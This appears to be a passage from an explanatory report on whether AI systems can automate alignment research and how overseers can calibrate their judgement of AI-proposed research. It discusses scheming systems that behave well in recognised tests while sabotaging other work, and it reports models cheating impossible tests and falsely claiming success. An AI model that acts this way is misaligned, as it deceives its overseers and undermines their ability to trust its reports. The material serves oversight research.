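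He suggests several experiments of this kind. Developers could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce the results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who missed the mistakes to find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, to estimate how it will do on problems that nobody can mark.

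The plan assumes the systems are not scheming. A system that recognised these experiments could behave well in them and sabotage other work. Carlsmith treats this as a separate danger that calls for stricter checks.

One reader objected that people can ultimately measure progress in AI capability by its effects, such as a company's revenue or the world's output of chips, but must rely on human judgement, which may be faulty, to measure progress in alignment. Developers can also recover from a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to make it safe. Capability research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith largely agreed and said this was one reason to slow capability research down. The objection gives a reason to expect too little time for his plan, but does not show that the plan would fail if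 there were enough.

A second reader doubted that, even in biology, experiments free the evaluator from making conceptual judgements. He had found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so somebody has to suspect that one of the experiments measures something else. Carlsmith answered that biologists could probably test this once an AI system suggested it.

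The reader accepted that they could check a suggestion but could not check an AI system's assurance that nothing is missing. So the officer should again ask for specific objections and give little weight to an AI system's approval.

### Errors that survive checking

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, gives reasons to expect serious errors even from AI systems that are not scheming. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as checking whether a photograph shows a bus, which nearly everyone can do even though hardly anyone can define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy and also hard to supervise, meaning that people systematically misjudge the answers.

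One of these tasks is deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is the officer's job. Another is judging how much substitute tests, such as tests of honesty, show about safety. Developers use these substitutes because they cannot put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see what it does.

Whole fields have misjudged such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory eventually corrected them. In alignment, the correction may come too late, because mistakenly judging a system safe can lead a company to deploy it.

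People can also go wrong when they combine pieces of evidence that are each sound. Suppose ten papers by AI systems each report a test for scheming, and a new system passes all ten. A harmless system always passes. If a common theory about how AI systems behave is correct, a scheming system has an even chance of passing each test, independently of the others. An overseer who trusted the theory and initially put the probability of scheming at 50% would lower it to about 0.1%.

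Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming system passes every test. A scheming system then has about a 10% chance of passing all ten, and the overseer should put the probability of scheming at about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower that estimate. Reviewers could check every paper closely and find no mistake, because each one correctly reports what follows from the theory.

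Copies of one AI system share assumptions, as human researchers do, but they also share their training, and they can produce so many papers that nobody can keep track of what depends on what. Some of their mistakes may be unlike any that reviewers have learned to look for. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Training an AI on reviewers' approval also tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the others.

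Many errors are still easy to catch. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its answers. A reviewer can expose a false report of success by running the program, but that check won't reveal a mistaken judgement about which theory of AI behaviour to trust.

### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

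Even expert reviewers' impressions of a plan can be a poor guide to its results. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea for getting better results from language models through prompting. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The team randomly assigned each researcher an idea on a topic they knew and did not tell them whether a person or the AI had written it.

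The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote them up as short papers. Then 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. Other experts had scored the ideas as written proposals in an earlier study. The table shows the average scores, out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
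|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A funder who relied on the scores given before the experiments would have preferred the AI's ideas on every measure. After the experiments, the human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, although with so few projects these differences could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference was statistically significant on all four measures. For individual ideas, scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated. Among the AI's ideas, those first rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

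Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers saw that some methods barely beat simple alternatives, cost a lot to run or lacked proper comparisons.

Some AI ideas had also promised more than a three-month project could deliver. One appealed to reviewers because it planned to have native speakers of several languages judge the results. The researcher used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. This happened to six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

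The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so it does not show that AI ideas are still worse than they look. The ideas were also all from one narrow kind of research. But evaluators may well have the same difficulty with newer models. The reviewers were specialists judging small projects in their own field, and they still could not tell from the proposals which ideas would work.

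### Tests on completed research

Carrying out every idea is too expensive, so the Security Institute's researchers suggest using questions that already have answers. In one kind of test, experts know the answer and non-experts try to reach it with an AI system's help. In another, people and AI systems work on a problem that researchers solved after the model's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorized the solution. Researchers could also give AI agents the notes and code from a half-finished project and compare how they continue it with what the original team did. To test reviewers, one team could have an AI system hide errors in papers for another team to find.

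Owen and Bye describe an early test that Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, ran on completed research. Several leading models had to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their techniques with one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the models' best efforts achieved only 15% of that technique's gains. The article is about whether AI can automate AI research, and its subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". So far the test covers only one human discovery, which may have been unusually good and therefore hard to match.

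Epoch has also tested models on its own work, which its staff can judge as experts. The October round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. But none of the six models tested that month met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

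In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A funder who used such a model to filter a thousand proposals, some by people and some by the model, might throw out the best ones. Researchers have tried smaller language models as grant reviewers, and those had other weaknesses, but a model's preference for its own output would be especially hard to notice in a ranking.

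### A worked calibration test

An organisation can use completed research to measure its own evaluators. Suppose an AI company has paid researchers to carry out 100 proposals by its AI system, and 20 of the proposals worked. An overseer who does not know the results reads all 100 and approves 30.

| | Worked | Failed | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| Rejected | 6 | 64 | 9% |

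Her hit rate, the share of approved proposals that worked, is 47%, compared with 20% for choosing at random. If the system writes 1,000 more proposals of the same kind, the company can expect her to approve about 300, of which about 140 will work, and to reject about 60 others that would have worked. The company should not fund all 300 on her approval alone, but it could give each a small trial.

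The share of approved proposals that work depends on how many of the proposals are good. Suppose only 5% of the next batch would work. The overseer approved 70% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones, so her approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5. Approval raises those odds from 1:19 to about 0.18, which is a probability of 16%. The company should reuse the multiplier but re-estimate the share of good proposals for each new batch.

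The multiplier is uncertain because only 20 of the test proposals worked. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 6, so an approved proposal in the new batch could have a chance of working from about 10% to 24%. A larger test would narrow this range but cost more. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researchers' time for 100 proposals would cost about $270,000, not including computing and reviews.

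Testing with problems that people have already solved takes fewer resources. But the company then knows the outcome only for proposals that resemble something people have tried, so the test leaves out the most original ones.

The test result may not carry over to new kinds of question, because the company can only build the test from proposals that succeed or fail within months. An overseer may judge those well because she recognises a weak comparison or an unrealistic budget. That skill would help her little in judging the claim that problems in logic matter for AI safety, which has no quick outcome to test her on. The company most needs to calibrate her on conceptual research, but this is also where calibration is hardest, because such research generally has few known outcomes.

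Her accuracy may also fall when the AI system changes, and a company that kept relying on the old test would not notice. Suppose the company trains the system to win her approval, and she then approves 90% of the good proposals and 75% of the bad ones. If 20% of all proposals are still good, the share of good ones among those she approves falls from 47% to 23%, barely above the 20% she would get by choosing at random.

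The company can measure some of this loss by testing the overseer on an unfamiliar topic with known outcomes. If her hit rate is 47% on experiments with language models but 30% on robotics, and both sets contain the same number of good proposals, she should be less confident about any new field. But the company cannot tell from this how far her hit rate would fall on the agenda in logic, which may differ from both topics more than they differ from each other.
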